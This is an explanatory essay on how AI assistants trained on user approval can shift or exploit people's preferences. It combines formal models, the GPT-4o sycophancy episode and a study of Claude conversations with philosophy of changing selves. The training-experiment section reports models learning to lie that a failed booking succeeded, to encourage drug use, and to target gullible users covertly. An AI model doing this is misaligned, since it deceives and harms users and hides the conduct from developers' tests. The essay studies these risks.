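| Privileged | Σ Rₜ(θ⋆), for one chosen state θ⋆ | Depends on θ⋆ | Depends on θ⋆ | Depends on θ⋆ |
| ParetoUD | No total; every θ must find the policy at least as good as π_noop | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |

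Real-time reward assumes that the person living through a moment should judge it. Recommender systems that learn from clicks come close to this, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Besides Bob's conversion, the paper describes a milder failure in a cooking game. A player starts out caring only about delivering plates, but comes to enjoy whatever she does often. Each dish needs three onions and one plate, so a player who likes handling onions gets more enjoyment from each dish than one who likes handling plates. A robot partner that maximised her real-time reward would block the plates until she gave up on them and came to enjoy handling onions instead.

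Final reward relies on hindsight, on the theory that people's judgements generally improve with time. The usual way of training chatbots on human feedback resembles it, since people compare answers after reading them. Final reward encourages influence even more than real-time reward does. Converting Bob increases the reward over a single step, because only the converted Bob judges, and he gives 100 where an unconverted Bob would have given 10. In Derek's case, the policy that earns the most reward is to push him into poetry until the last step and then stop, apparently so that he has his old ambition back when he judges.

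Initial reward, which counts only the person's first preferences, leaves natural Bob alone but can lead to *lock-in*, holding a person to old preferences after they have changed, or would have changed, their mind. If Bob already believes the theories when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him a believer and bring him back if he drifts away. A therapy chatbot could do the same to a patient who at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought and would later have questioned them. Asking the patient again every few months may not help, since someone the chatbot has kept in one state may well ask to stay in it.

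Derek's case, which Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows a less obvious fault. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he is doing nothing about it. His assistant could motivate him, but he would then come to dislike the poet's life and score each further step of it at −10. An assistant that optimizes for his initial preferences, which still favour poetry, will keep encouraging him however miserable he becomes. This objective doesn't reward changing his preferences for its own sake. They change because he gets what he wanted, and Ana's may change in the same way if she gets the calm she asked for.

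Natural-shifts reward judges each step by the preferences the person would have had by then if the system had done nothing. This lets people grow, so it avoids some lock-in. But the system no longer aims to help anyone grow beyond the path they were already on. It also doesn't help Derek or the feed user. Without the system, Derek would have remained an unfulfilled would-be poet who still favored poetry, and the feed user would still have liked clickbait.

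Under constrained real-time reward, the system may not alter that path at all, but it may please the person within that limit. This prevents influence by definition and has the drawbacks of any such ban. In most of the paper's examples, the only policy left is to do nothing.

That drawback would be easier to accept if it protected only people like Bob. Carroll and colleagues compare his case with that of Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone while an AI trainer considers nudging her to exercise. When tired, Diana scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. When energised, she scores them at +100 and −100. These are the same numbers as Bob's, yet many people would think that nudging Diana is fine and that converting Bob is not. A formula that uses only the scores and the transitions has to treat the two cases alike, so if it leaves Bob alone, it must also leave Diana alone.

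With myopic reward, the system considers only one step at a time, so it cannot gain from the user's future preferences. This protects Bob while he is in his natural state, but it doesn't protect the feed user, because clickbait earns reward immediately. A system that ignores the future is also less useful for tasks that require planning.

With a privileged reward, the designer picks one cognitive state as the right one and uses its scores throughout. This might be Diana's state when she has energy, or that of an idealised version of the user who knows more and thinks more clearly, as in a well-known proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The objective is good if the choice is good, but the model doesn't specify how to choose. Derek will still end up an unhappy poet if the designer privileges his ambitious state.

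The last objective, ParetoUD, is the paper's own. "UD" stands for unambiguously desirable, which means that every reachable version of the person expects to do at least as well under the policy as under inaction. In symbols, EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ, where EU_θ is the total reward the person expects when in state θ. From the policies that pass, the designer picks one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one version of the person and at least as good for all the rest. ParetoUD allows influence that every version would welcome, but it also gives each version a veto, so tired Diana can block exercise that energised Diana would welcome. Even a policy that every version accepts may not look benign. In one example, a man drinks less water than he means to, and ParetoUD permits an assistant to make him more anxious about dehydration so that he drinks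 more, an outcome the paper describes as hard to assess.

### Why changing the horizon does not solve it

Shortening an AI system's planning horizon removes some kinds of influence, but not all. Converting Bob increases reward only from the third step, so a system that plans two steps ahead has no incentive to do it. That system also cannot learn a strategy that takes ten steps, and it has no use for one that lowers reward at first and raises it only after the second step. A short horizon doesn't prevent clickbait, because the reward comes first. The user clicks today and trusts the feed less tomorrow, and a system with a one-step horizon doesn't take the loss of trust into account. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube tried longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and that this worked.

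Bob's problem returns over longer horizons. The paper proves this for a simple class of cases in which nothing is random and the person has two possible cognitive states, the first of which they cannot return to after leaving it. If the average real-time reward per step is higher in the long run with influence than under any policy without it, then over a long enough horizon every policy that maximises the total reward will influence the person. This is because the reward initially lost by influencing the person is lost only once, while the advantage keeps accumulating.

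There may be no safe range of horizons either. In one constructed example, the rewards of influence start high and then decline, so influence is worthwhile only over horizons of 6 to 15 steps. In a more contrived example, it is worthwhile exactly when the horizon is odd. Real systems can also influence people in several ways at once. A horizon long enough to stop a feed from promoting clickbait may also be long enough to make promoting habit-forming content rewarding. When Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2024, it was still an open question whether commercial feeds had learned such behavior.

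### What the model takes for granted

The definition of influence depends on an option to do nothing, which many real systems lack. A feed, for example, has to show something. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count ordinary news as inaction, a choice they admit is somewhat arbitrary. They defend using inaction as a baseline for theoretical work, and add that designers who cannot say what inaction would be have even more reason to be cautious.

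The model also assumes that the designer knows every reward function the person could come to have and how each action would move her between them. No designer knows this, but the assumption strengthens the paper's argument. If choosing an objective is this hard with perfect information, better information about users won't settle the choice. The argument is sound for these eight objectives, but it doesn't rule out a better ninth. The comparison of Bob and Diana suggests that such an objective would need to take some account of how the change came about.

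Another gap in the model matters more for Ana. Its reward functions score events in the world but cannot directly score a change from one reward function to another, so the model has no separate way to represent a second-order desire, such as wanting to go on caring about one's career. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that adding such desires would help to capture personal autonomy.

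Their conclusion is more hopeful than their examples. There may be no optimal way to serve someone whose preferences change, but people mostly do an acceptable job of helping friends and children, whose preferences change all the time, without a theory. People also make collective decisions despite proofs that no method of combining everyone's preferences has all the properties one would like. An AI assistant might similarly make acceptable trade-offs without an optimum to aim for. This is plausible, but unlike a friend, an assistant may be retrained every few weeks to earn more approval.

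### Training on simulated approval

A mathematical incentive has no effect unless training produces the behaviour it favours. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether this would happen with a language model in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. Other language models played its users and supplied the equivalent of a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers repeatedly trained the model to produce more of what got a thumbs up and less of what got a thumbs down, collecting new conversations with the updated model after each round.

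They set up four kinds of conversation in which bad behaviour could earn good ratings:

- In therapy conversations, users described a strong urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and approved of replies that supported it. The model learned to encourage them.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to raise doubts about whether the trip was a good idea.
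- In advice conversations, users were undecided about trying something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead enjoyed it and rated later replies more highly, and the model learned to leave out the risks.
- In political conversations, the model learned to agree strongly with the user's views, however extreme.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Larger models from another family, Gemma 2, developed it too.

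At first, every simulated user was exploitable. This is unrealistic for therapy, where many people value hard truths, so the researchers made most of the therapy users reward sound advice and only a minority reward harmful encouragement. Even when that minority was 2% of users, the model learned to identify them and give them harmful encouragement while treating the other 98% properly. It identified them from character descriptions implying that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The effect persisted when the descriptions no longer implied this, so the model could use other cues associated with exploitable feedback.

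This kind of targeting is hard to detect. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language, the model trained with 2% exploitable users scored about the same as the original. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, improved the scores on those tests but made little difference to the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. The researchers also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model learned to talk the user out of the trip in subtler ways instead of lying that the booking had succeeded.

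The team also asked one trained model to write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes alongside explicit plans to manipulate them. As Williams and colleagues point out, a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches an answer, so this is weak evidence of anything like intent. But it does suggest that a developer would learn little by asking such a model whether it was acting in the user's interests.

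No real person took part in these experiments, and the researchers wrote the rules that rewarded bad behaviour. They acknowledge that the advice setting was unrealistic. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. When the team tried up to ten, training became unstable and the model did no more harm than before. The model mostly learned to exploit weaknesses that users already had, and no experiment of this kind has shown that training leads a model to slowly change what someone wants, as in Ana's case. Still, the result requires only that a few real people sometimes reward advice that is bad for them. Training on the ratings of paid strangers carries less of this risk, because the model usually has no information about who will rate it and so cannot tailor its behaviour to them.

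### The GPT-4o update

A few months later, OpenAI accidentally ran something like this experiment on real users. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

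OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to the company's account, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also conceded that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. In terms of the model above, the new reward was close to myopic.

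According to the newsletter article *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI had some warning, because some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off". But the company had also run A/B tests, which give different users different versions of a product, and favourable responses from the users whom the model was flattering persuaded it to go ahead.

OpenAI changed several things at once, so the episode cannot show how much of the sycophancy came from training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. There is also no evidence that three days of flattery changed anyone's dispositions. But the episode does show that a developer can train on real approval, get a model that it considers harmful, and still see good results in its own tests. Users noticed and complained because the flattery was crude and widespread. A model that behaved this way with only one user in fifty would have been much harder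 to catch.

### Approval in real conversations

The largest study of the problem in ordinary use comes mainly from Anthropic and covers its own chatbot. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, language models classified the conversations and summarised them in groups. The researchers looked for three ways a conversation could disempower a user: by distorting her picture of reality, by replacing her value judgements with the AI's, or by leading her to act against her own values.

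Researchers can seldom tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so the study mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. A user who repeatedly asks whether her partner is a bad person and accepts each verdict counts as having handed over a value judgement, even if she would have reached the same verdicts herself. Severe potential for distorting reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations. The severe forms of the other two were rarer, though each occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations.

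These averages include programming, which made up about 40% of use and carried little risk. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of disempowerment. The summaries describe Claude confirming users' belief that they were under elaborate surveillance, calling partners "toxic" or "narcissistic", and writing romantic messages that users apparently sent word for word. In most cases the users had asked for this, and few pushed back.

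To find out whether users liked such conversations, Sharma and colleagues examined a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs up than the average, for all three kinds and across subject areas. This is what one would expect if training on raw approval encouraged such behaviour. But people choose whether to leave a rating, and the researchers could not see how the same users would have rated a different reply. Some may like to defer to an adviser, as people do with doctors.

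The ratings differed when there were signs that the potential harm had actually occurred. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs because of the chatbot still gave above-average ratings. Ratings were well below average when users' actions or value judgements seemed to have been distorted, and these users often expressed regret. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted and then said things like "it wasn't me". Ratings therefore seem to reflect these harms mainly when users recognise them, and a user whose standards have shifted along with the harm may never recognise it.

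Developers rarely train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone. Many also use a preference model, which is trained to predict which replies people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. The chosen replies were disempowering about as often as replies picked without it, so the preference model did not clearly increase disempowerment, but it did not reduce it either.

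In the main sample, actual distortion of reality appeared in 0.048% of conversations and actual distortion of action in 0.018%. The researchers found no case of actually distorted value judgement, the kind closest to what happened to Ana. This offers limited reassurance, because the method assesses one conversation at a time and can detect harm only if the user shows some sign of it before the conversation ends. The researchers observe that people can lose touch with their values over years and recognise it only much later. Ana talked to her system for three months and was content at the end, so no single transcript would have contained a complaint.

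## Should the system serve the person as they are or as they will be?

Training on Ana's approval favours her final rating of nine out of ten over the two she would have given at the start, because she gives it after she has changed, but that doesn't make the nine the better standard. Philosophers have long argued about a version of this problem that doesn't involve AI, in which a person has to decide something now and expects her values to change. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) lists the standards she could use: the values she has when she decides, those she will have when she feels the effects, those she holds for longest, or some mixture.

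### Present aims, or all times equally

The simplest answer is that only present aims count. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) calls this the present-aim theory and supports it by attacking a rival, the self-interest theory. Under that rival theory, a rational person may ignore other people's desires but must give equal weight to all of her own, including future ones. Parfit thinks this position is unstable because its defenders need to explain why it matters so much who has a desire but not when they have it. Ana wants the promotion on the day she asks for calm, so on the present-aim theory, a prediction that she will stop wanting it gives her no reason to let it go.

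Thomas Nagel defended the opposite view, temporal neutrality, in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). On this view, the date of a reason makes no difference to its force. Someone who will need to speak Italian in Rome in six weeks already has a reason to start learning it, even if he doesn't want to today. This fits ordinary prudence well. In *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, Shemmer examines how philosophers who trace all reasons to desires might explain it, and agrees that future reasons sometimes have authority in a present decision.

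Neutrality is harder to accept when values change. Parfit quotes Nagel's example of a young man who values sex, spontaneity and risk but expects to value security, status and wealth in twenty years. Nagel allows that the man might treat both sets of values as mere preferences and keep a respectable middle age possible, but he might also be so convinced that his future values are worthless that he gives them no weight. Parfit points out that giving both sets of values equal weight would require him to avoid signing petitions that might embarrass his conservative later self, however contemptible he now found that self's opinions. Parfit concludes that the present-aim theory is right about desires that rest on value judgements, because nobody can sincerely treat what she believes to be worthless as equal to what she believes to be worthwhile.

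One might object that people grow wiser. Parfit replies that someone who expects a particular change of mind, and thinks it will be an improvement, has in effect already changed her mind. He takes more seriously the worry that it is arrogant to trust one's present judgement over all others. But he argues that this worry, if it has any force, supports giving weight to the values of other sensible people as well as to one's own later values.

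Many desires don't rest on judgements of this kind. Between the ages of 7 and 24, Parfit most wanted to be a poet, and he wanted this even if his desires later changed. He then lost the desire without deciding that poetry mattered less. If all times count equally, that old desire should still give him some reason to write poems. Most people would find this odd, but a defender of neutrality can't dismiss the desire because it is past without admitting that timing matters.

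Ana's ambition could be of either kind. If she wanted the promotion because she thinks people should use their talents, and she still thinks so, then, like Parfit, she has lost a desire but kept the judgement behind it. A system that follows the present-aim theory would protect her ambition at the outset if somebody foresaw the danger. But on day 90 her present aims no longer include the promotion, so the system has no reason to restore her ambition.

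### Going by the preferences she will live with

The best argument for later preferences is that the later self has to live with the result. In one of Pettigrew's cases, Erik can pay an extra £50 into his pension scheme now for a trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety. He would love the trip today but expects to hate it at ninety. He would be foolish to buy it based on his current tastes, because he doesn't expect to have them when he takes the trip.

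Another of Pettigrew's cases makes the argument look weaker. Fernando can bind himself now to give a tenth of his pension to effective charities. He thinks this is important, but expects that when he retires he will prefer to leave the money to his children. He will live with that decision too, yet it is far from obvious that he should defer to that later preference. The fact that someone will live with the result is a strong reason to follow her later preferences when her comfort and enjoyment are at stake, but a weaker one when she cares about more than how her own life feels.

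The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a test for "nudges", which are changes in how a choice is presented that leave all the options open. As *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) explains it, a nudge passes if people would afterwards judge themselves better off, given full information and no errors of reasoning. The philosopher L. A. Paul and Sunstein later raised a problem with this test. Suppose a government nudges a contentedly childless man into adopting. He bonds with the child and is sincerely glad he adopted, so the nudge passes, even though it went against what he wanted at the time.

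Asking him both before and afterwards seems to solve this problem and would also protect Ana, who would say no beforehand, but it can still allow a change that leaves someone valuing her life far less. Pettigrew borrows an example from the philosopher Krister Bykvist. A woman values life as a parent at 128 and life without children at 120. If she adopts, everything will look bleaker to her, and she will value parenthood at 12 and childlessness at 8. She prefers parenthood at both times, so a nudge towards adoption passes the test. Yet adopting takes her from a life she values at 120 to one she values at 12. ParetoUD, the objective that gives every version of a person a veto, would also allow the nudge, because each version of her prefers parenthood by her own scores.

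### Weighing the selves together

Pettigrew's solution is to treat a person as a group of past, present and future selves, on whose behalf the present self decides. A *local utility* is the value one of these selves puts on a whole course of life. A *global utility* is the weighted average of the local utilities, and a person should choose the option with the highest global utility. In symbols, G(o) = w₁u₁(o) + w₂u₂(o) + …, where o is an outcome, uᵢ(o) is the value self i puts on it, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. The average for an outcome includes only the selves who exist in it.

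Here is the method applied to Ana, with invented utilities out of ten and just two selves, one now and one in three months.

| Who is judging | Ambition kept, nerves and all | Calm, ambition gone |
|---|---|---|
| Ana now | 6 | 2 |
| Ana later, if the system calms her | 3 | 9 |
| Ana later, if it does not | 6 | 2 |

If she keeps her ambition, both selves value that life at 6, so its global utility is 6 whatever the weights. The global utility of a calm life depends on how much weight each self gets.

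| Weight on Ana now | Weight on Ana later | Global utility of calm | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¾ | ¼ | ¾ × 2 + ¼ × 9 = 3.75 | Keep the ambition |
| ¼ | ¾ | ¼ × 2 + ¾ × 9 = 7.25 | Take the calm |

The recommendation changes when the weight on the present Ana falls below three sevenths, or about 43%. Pettigrew's rules allow weights above and below that threshold. A person must normally give every self some weight, unless its values are morally abhorrent, and she may have to give more to a self who has made sacrifices or who will bear most of the consequences. Beyond that she has discretion. Ana could favour her present self because she hardly recognises the placid woman she would become, or her later self because she may live as that woman for forty years.

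Ana can also reverse the answer without changing her principles. Suppose she always gives three quarters of the weight to whichever self is present. Before the three months she refuses the calm, and afterwards she approves of it, by 7.25 to 6. Pettigrew therefore proposes that a nudge is legitimate only if global utilities favour it both before and after. With these weights, Ana's treatment fails the test only because her global utilities don't favour it beforehand. The test also protects Bykvist's parent, since adoption scores 99 against 120 at a weighting of three quarters to one quarter.

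The method, like the sum of Bob's scores, needs a common scale, and Pettigrew devotes a chapter to this problem. If the later Ana just scores more generously, so that her nine is worth only seven on the scale she uses now, the second set of weights gives calm 5.75 and she should keep the ambition after all.

A worse problem here is that extreme satisfaction can outweigh everything else. In Pettigrew's version of the adoption nudge, the man at first values childlessness at 12 and parenthood at 8, but ends up valuing parenthood at 128. Even with only a quarter of the weight, his later self raises the global utility of adoption to 38, and Pettigrew accepts that the government may nudge him. That may be tolerable for parenthood, where nobody chooses how fond the parent will become, but a system that could adjust Ana's contentment could choose how much she would later value the outcome.

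### Who may set the weights?

Pettigrew says the person deciding should set the weights, at the time she decides. She must give her later self some weight, but she needn't adopt the weights that self would have chosen, just as someone who decides for a group needn't ask how each member would have divided the votes. So Ana should set the weights at the start, and the system should find out what they are.

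Most people have never decided how much weight to give their present and future preferences. Pettigrew argues that a government may still act for such a person if there is a fact about how she would set the weights on reflection, and if it has good evidence of that fact. The evidence will usually be what similar people choose. If there is no such fact, the government should leave her alone. He objects to governments having this kind of power, and compares shaping what citizens want to putting party propaganda in schools. He doesn't appeal to autonomy, because on many accounts a person is autonomous if she endorses her aims on reflection, and a successfully nudged person does. He suggests that his objection may extend to any actor with great power over someone's life, which seems to include a company whose assistant counsels millions of people every day.

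An AI system raises two further problems. Pettigrew observes that people tend to give less weight to future selves with whom they don't identify. A system that talks to Ana every evening could make her calmer future self seem familiar and appealing, and so influence the weights before she sets them. It could also change the utilities, because the self that an outcome produces is one of the selves that judge it. Statistical evidence doesn't solve this if the "similar people" are earlier customers whom the system has already calmed. It would be safer for someone to tell Ana that her ambition is at risk, and for her then to set the weights herself before the calming starts.

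Even then she could treat her later self badly. Parfit argues that people may rationally care less about parts of their future to which they are less closely connected psychologically, for example by shared memories, intentions and character traits. But he also argues that great imprudence may then be morally wrong, much as harming someone else is, and that this strengthens the case for paternalism. On this view, a system could have grounds to refuse an instruction that would make the later Ana miserable.

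### The Russian nobleman

In most of these cases a person chooses for herself, but in Parfit's best-known example someone else makes the choice. He first told it in *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) and again, with small changes, in the 1984 book.

A young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. He says that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, "I want you to think that I cease to exist." He wants her to regard the man who then asks her to revoke the document as only a later self. The 1984 version says "corrupted later self",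 which rather prejudges the question. She promises. In middle age he loses his ideals, asks her to revoke the document and tells her that he releases her from the promise.

Normally this would release her. Most people think anyone of sound mind can release others from their promises to him, whatever those promises say. Parfit compares this to a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to ignore any later order. If he then orders a retreat, they should retreat. There are exceptions, such as a smoker who has asked a friend never to give her cigarettes and now begs for one, but Parfit explains these by saying that addiction clouds judgement. He stipulates that the wife doesn't think her husband's judgement is clouded.

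Parfit explains that she can believe she is still bound because she may think of her promise as made to the young man, who has in a sense been replaced. The middle-aged husband cannot release her from it, any more than he could release her from a promise to someone who had died. She loved and married the young man, and would feel she was betraying that young man if she did what her husband now asks.

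Parfit concludes that this way of thinking is intelligible and that it may express more of the truth than simply saying that the two are the same man. It fits his view that personal identity consists only in psychological and physical continuity, so that the connections between parts of a life can be strong or weak. He describes what the wife might plausibly believe and grants that she may feel obligations to two different people, but he doesn't say which should prevail or conclude that she ought to refuse. He also says that there are no fixed criteria for when a new self begins, and that people can abuse talk of different selves, as a bank robber would if he blamed the morning's robbery on his past self.

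The wife has two advantages that Ana's system lacks. First, her husband told her in advance which of his commitments mattered most and what to do if he lost them. Ana gave no such instruction, and how much force such a self-binding directive would have is a separate question. Second, the wife did nothing to bring about the change in her husband. If she had spent twenty years talking him out of socialism and had then accepted his release, few people would think that she had kept her promise. Likewise, the system can hardly rely on the later Ana's permission to forget the promotion, because it made her into someone who would give that permission.

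### Experiences that nobody can assess in advance

All these methods assume that Ana can tell beforehand how good the later life would be. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul denied that this is possible for an important class of choices. Villiger's survey, also called *Transformative Experience*, describes the two kinds of change involved. An experience transforms someone *epistemically* if it teaches her something she could not have learned without it, and *personally* if it radically changes her point of view. Becoming a parent is the standard example of both.

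Paul argues that people cannot make such choices in the usual way, by imagining each future and picking the better one. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives two reasons: the chooser doesn't know what the experience will be like, and the experience will alter the values by which she judges it. In *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (Paul, 2019), she must choose whether to become a vampire. Dracula's minions all say that of course she should. They have the experience she lacks, but they also have a vampire's tastes.

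Paul suggests that a person can ask whether she wants to discover what the new life is like and who she would become, instead of asking which life will be better. This makes sense for someone who knows she is choosing a discovery. But Ana thought she was getting help with her nerves, so nobody could defend the result by saying she had chosen to find out what life without ambition was like.

Others think the ordinary method still works. *Religious Experience, Voluntarist Reasons, and the Transformative Experience Puzzle* (Chan, 2016) reports that many philosophers replied that decision theory exists to handle uncertainty, including this kind. *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (Harman, 2015) denies that pregnancy and parenthood are beyond imagining, and argues that even if they were, a woman could rely on what mothers tell her. Harman also considers the objection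 that parents may be unreliable witnesses, because they are glad their children exist and may mistake this for evidence that having them was the better choice.

Testimony could help Ana. She has presumably been calm before, so she can understand much of what she needs to know, and former users could warn her that their interest in work had faded. Their reports of what happened to them would be more useful than their verdicts on whether it was worth it, since people can presumably describe a change accurately even if it has altered their values.

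### "She will be glad"

People often decide what to do by predicting what they will be glad to have done. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (Harman, 2009), Harman is deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a film. She realises that she will be glad tomorrow if she works and concludes that she should, which looks like good reasoning. But a fourteen-year-old could reason in the same way that she should have a baby now because she will love it and be glad she had it. That looks like bad reasoning, even though her later gladness would be perfectly sensible.

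Harman identifies a principle that would justify both inferences. If someone can reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, when she will be no less informed and no worse a judge, then she should have that preference already. A similar principle is plausible for beliefs, because beliefs are supposed to be true and the truth doesn't change. Harman argues that the principle fails for preferences, because what someone can reasonably prefer depends partly on whom she loves and who she has become. The mother can reasonably prefer the world that contains her child while admitting that it would have been better to wait. The girl doesn't yet have a child to love, so she doesn't have this reason to prefer that world.

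On Harman's account, expected gladness is still evidence, but other facts can defeat it. The gladness may be unreasonable, as with a drug that leaves someone delighted with terrible decisions. It may also come from misleading information, attachment to a particular person, or an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. The last of these fits Ana, and Harman's closest example is about joining the army reserves. Someone who likes being lazy and challenging authority expects that service would make her tough and respectful, and that she would then value those traits. Harman denies that this gives her a reason to enlist.

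Asking which choice would make the user gladder doesn't help either. Harman imagines Mary, who is barely coping with four children. If she has a fifth, the whole family will be worse off, but she will be passionately glad of the child. If she doesn't, she will be mildly glad to have been prudent. Choosing by how glad she would be therefore favors the worse choice, and a system trained to produce the highest ratings would make the same mistake.

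Later gladness is even weaker evidence when the intervention produces it directly. Gladness is evidence that a treatment helped someone only if the people it helps are more likely to be glad than the people it harms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a treatment helps 500 people and harms another 500, without affecting their judgement. If 90% of those it helps and 20% of those it harms are glad of it, then 550 people are glad, and 82% of them were helped. Now suppose the treatment also makes people contented, so that 95% of those it helps and 85% of those it harms are glad. Then 900 people are glad, but only 53% of them were helped. A developer would see satisfaction rise from 55% to 90% while learning almost nothing about whether the treatment works. Complaints would still be informative, since 75 of the 100 people who aren't glad would be people the treatment had harmed.

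A stricter test is based on what Ana would think if the system had left her alone. Harman discusses a similar principle, that someone should do a thing if she would be glad of having done it and would regret not having done it. The film-goer's case passes, because she would wish the next day that she had worked. Ana's doesn't, because without the system she would have kept her ambition and been glad to have it. Harman leaves open whether the principle is true, and Bykvist's example of the parent is an apparent counterexample, because she would regret staying childless but would still be worse off with a child. Even so, the test has the advantage of relying on a judgment that the system hasn't influenced.

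### Users who waver and assistants that lag

AI researchers have begun to use this literature and measure the instability it assumes. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in eight ways, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past drinking. Each session contained 60 comparisons, and six of them recurred twice in every session. The 404 people in the analysis completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

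People departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison, and more often when the choice involved harder trade-offs. The researchers then trained models to predict each person's choices. Error rates were 5 to 16 percentage points higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable, depending on the kind of model. Predictions for the least stable group also tended to be worse when the training data was older.

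Keswani and colleagues argue that whether an AI should follow a person's earlier preference, the later one, both or neither depends on why the preference changed. Some participants came to rely more heavily on the one feature they cared about most. They may have worked out what they really thought, or they may have been tired. The researchers can't tell which from the choices alone, so they recommend also asking people for their reasons. The participants were laypeople making hypothetical decisions over a period of days, so the study provides little evidence about deep changes of value. But their answers changed even though nobody was trying to influence them. So if Ana's two and her nine were each measured only once, some of the difference between them could be noise.

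Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study an assistant that holds its user back. In their mathematical model, a user's values move towards whatever suits her changing circumstances. The assistant builds a picture of her values from her past behaviour, and its influence pulls her back towards that picture. If circumstances change steadily, she ends up trailing behind them by a fixed distance:

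lag = (v / w) × (1 + α / λ)

Here v is the speed at which circumstances change, w is how readily she learns from them, α is the strength of the assistant's pull, and λ is how quickly it updates its picture of her. Without an assistant, α is zero and the lag is v / w. At the paper's default settings, where α and λ are both 0.1, the assistant doubles that lag. If α is raised to 0.5, the assistant multiplies it by six.

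The distance between the user's values and the assistant's picture of them is v / λ and doesn't depend on α. In the model, people keep using an assistant as long as that distance is small, so they trust one that holds them back a lot as much as one that hardly affects them. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. They connect the result to Pettigrew's theory, since a system that learns only from historical preferences gives all the weight to past selves and none to future ones.

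They propose that when the user falls behind, the assistant should weaken its influence on the user and update its picture of them faster. This frees the user in their simulations, but the assistant must know which values suit the user's circumstances, and the model supplies that information. The model also scores people by how well they fit in, although the researchers acknowledge that resisting social change is sometimes a moral duty. And the remedy is for an assistant that holds the user to their earlier self, whereas Ana's system helped to create her later one. If it updated its picture of her faster, it would drop the promotion from her goals as soon as she lost interest, and would have no reason to mention it again.

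## Which changes of mind are legitimate?

Even an assistant that updates its picture of Ana quickly needs to know what kind of change she has undergone. Nora Ammann's 2023 workshop paper, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, distinguishes legitimate from illegitimate changes of value. It argues that AI systems should neither cause the illegitimate ones nor prevent the legitimate ones, but the two are hard to tell apart.

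Philosophers have proposed several tests, and three versions of Ana's case help compare them. In all three, she asks for calm, gets it, and three months later no longer wants the promotion. In the coaching version, an AI coach talks with her most evenings, questions the thoughts that keep her awake, and asks openly whether the job is worth what she gives up for it. In the feed version, an app she installed to relax quietly shows her fewer posts about colleagues' careers and more about people who left demanding jobs. In the stimulation version, she asks for a device that sends current into her brain. Her doctors tell her everything they know about it, but they don't know that it can affect ambition.

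### Does she stand behind the result?

The simplest test is that a change is legitimate if the person endorses the desires it leaves her with. Using Frankfurt's account of second-order volitions, we can define endorsing a desire as *identifying* with it, which means wanting it to move you to act. People regard some of their other desires, such as a smoker's craving, as intruders. In *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, Sider follows Frankfurt in using "wanton" for someone who doesn't care which desires move them.

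The later Ana passes the test in all three versions. Her contentment doesn't feel alien to her, and she would decline an offer to restore her old drive. At the start she would have disowned the same contentment, so the result depends on when someone asks her.

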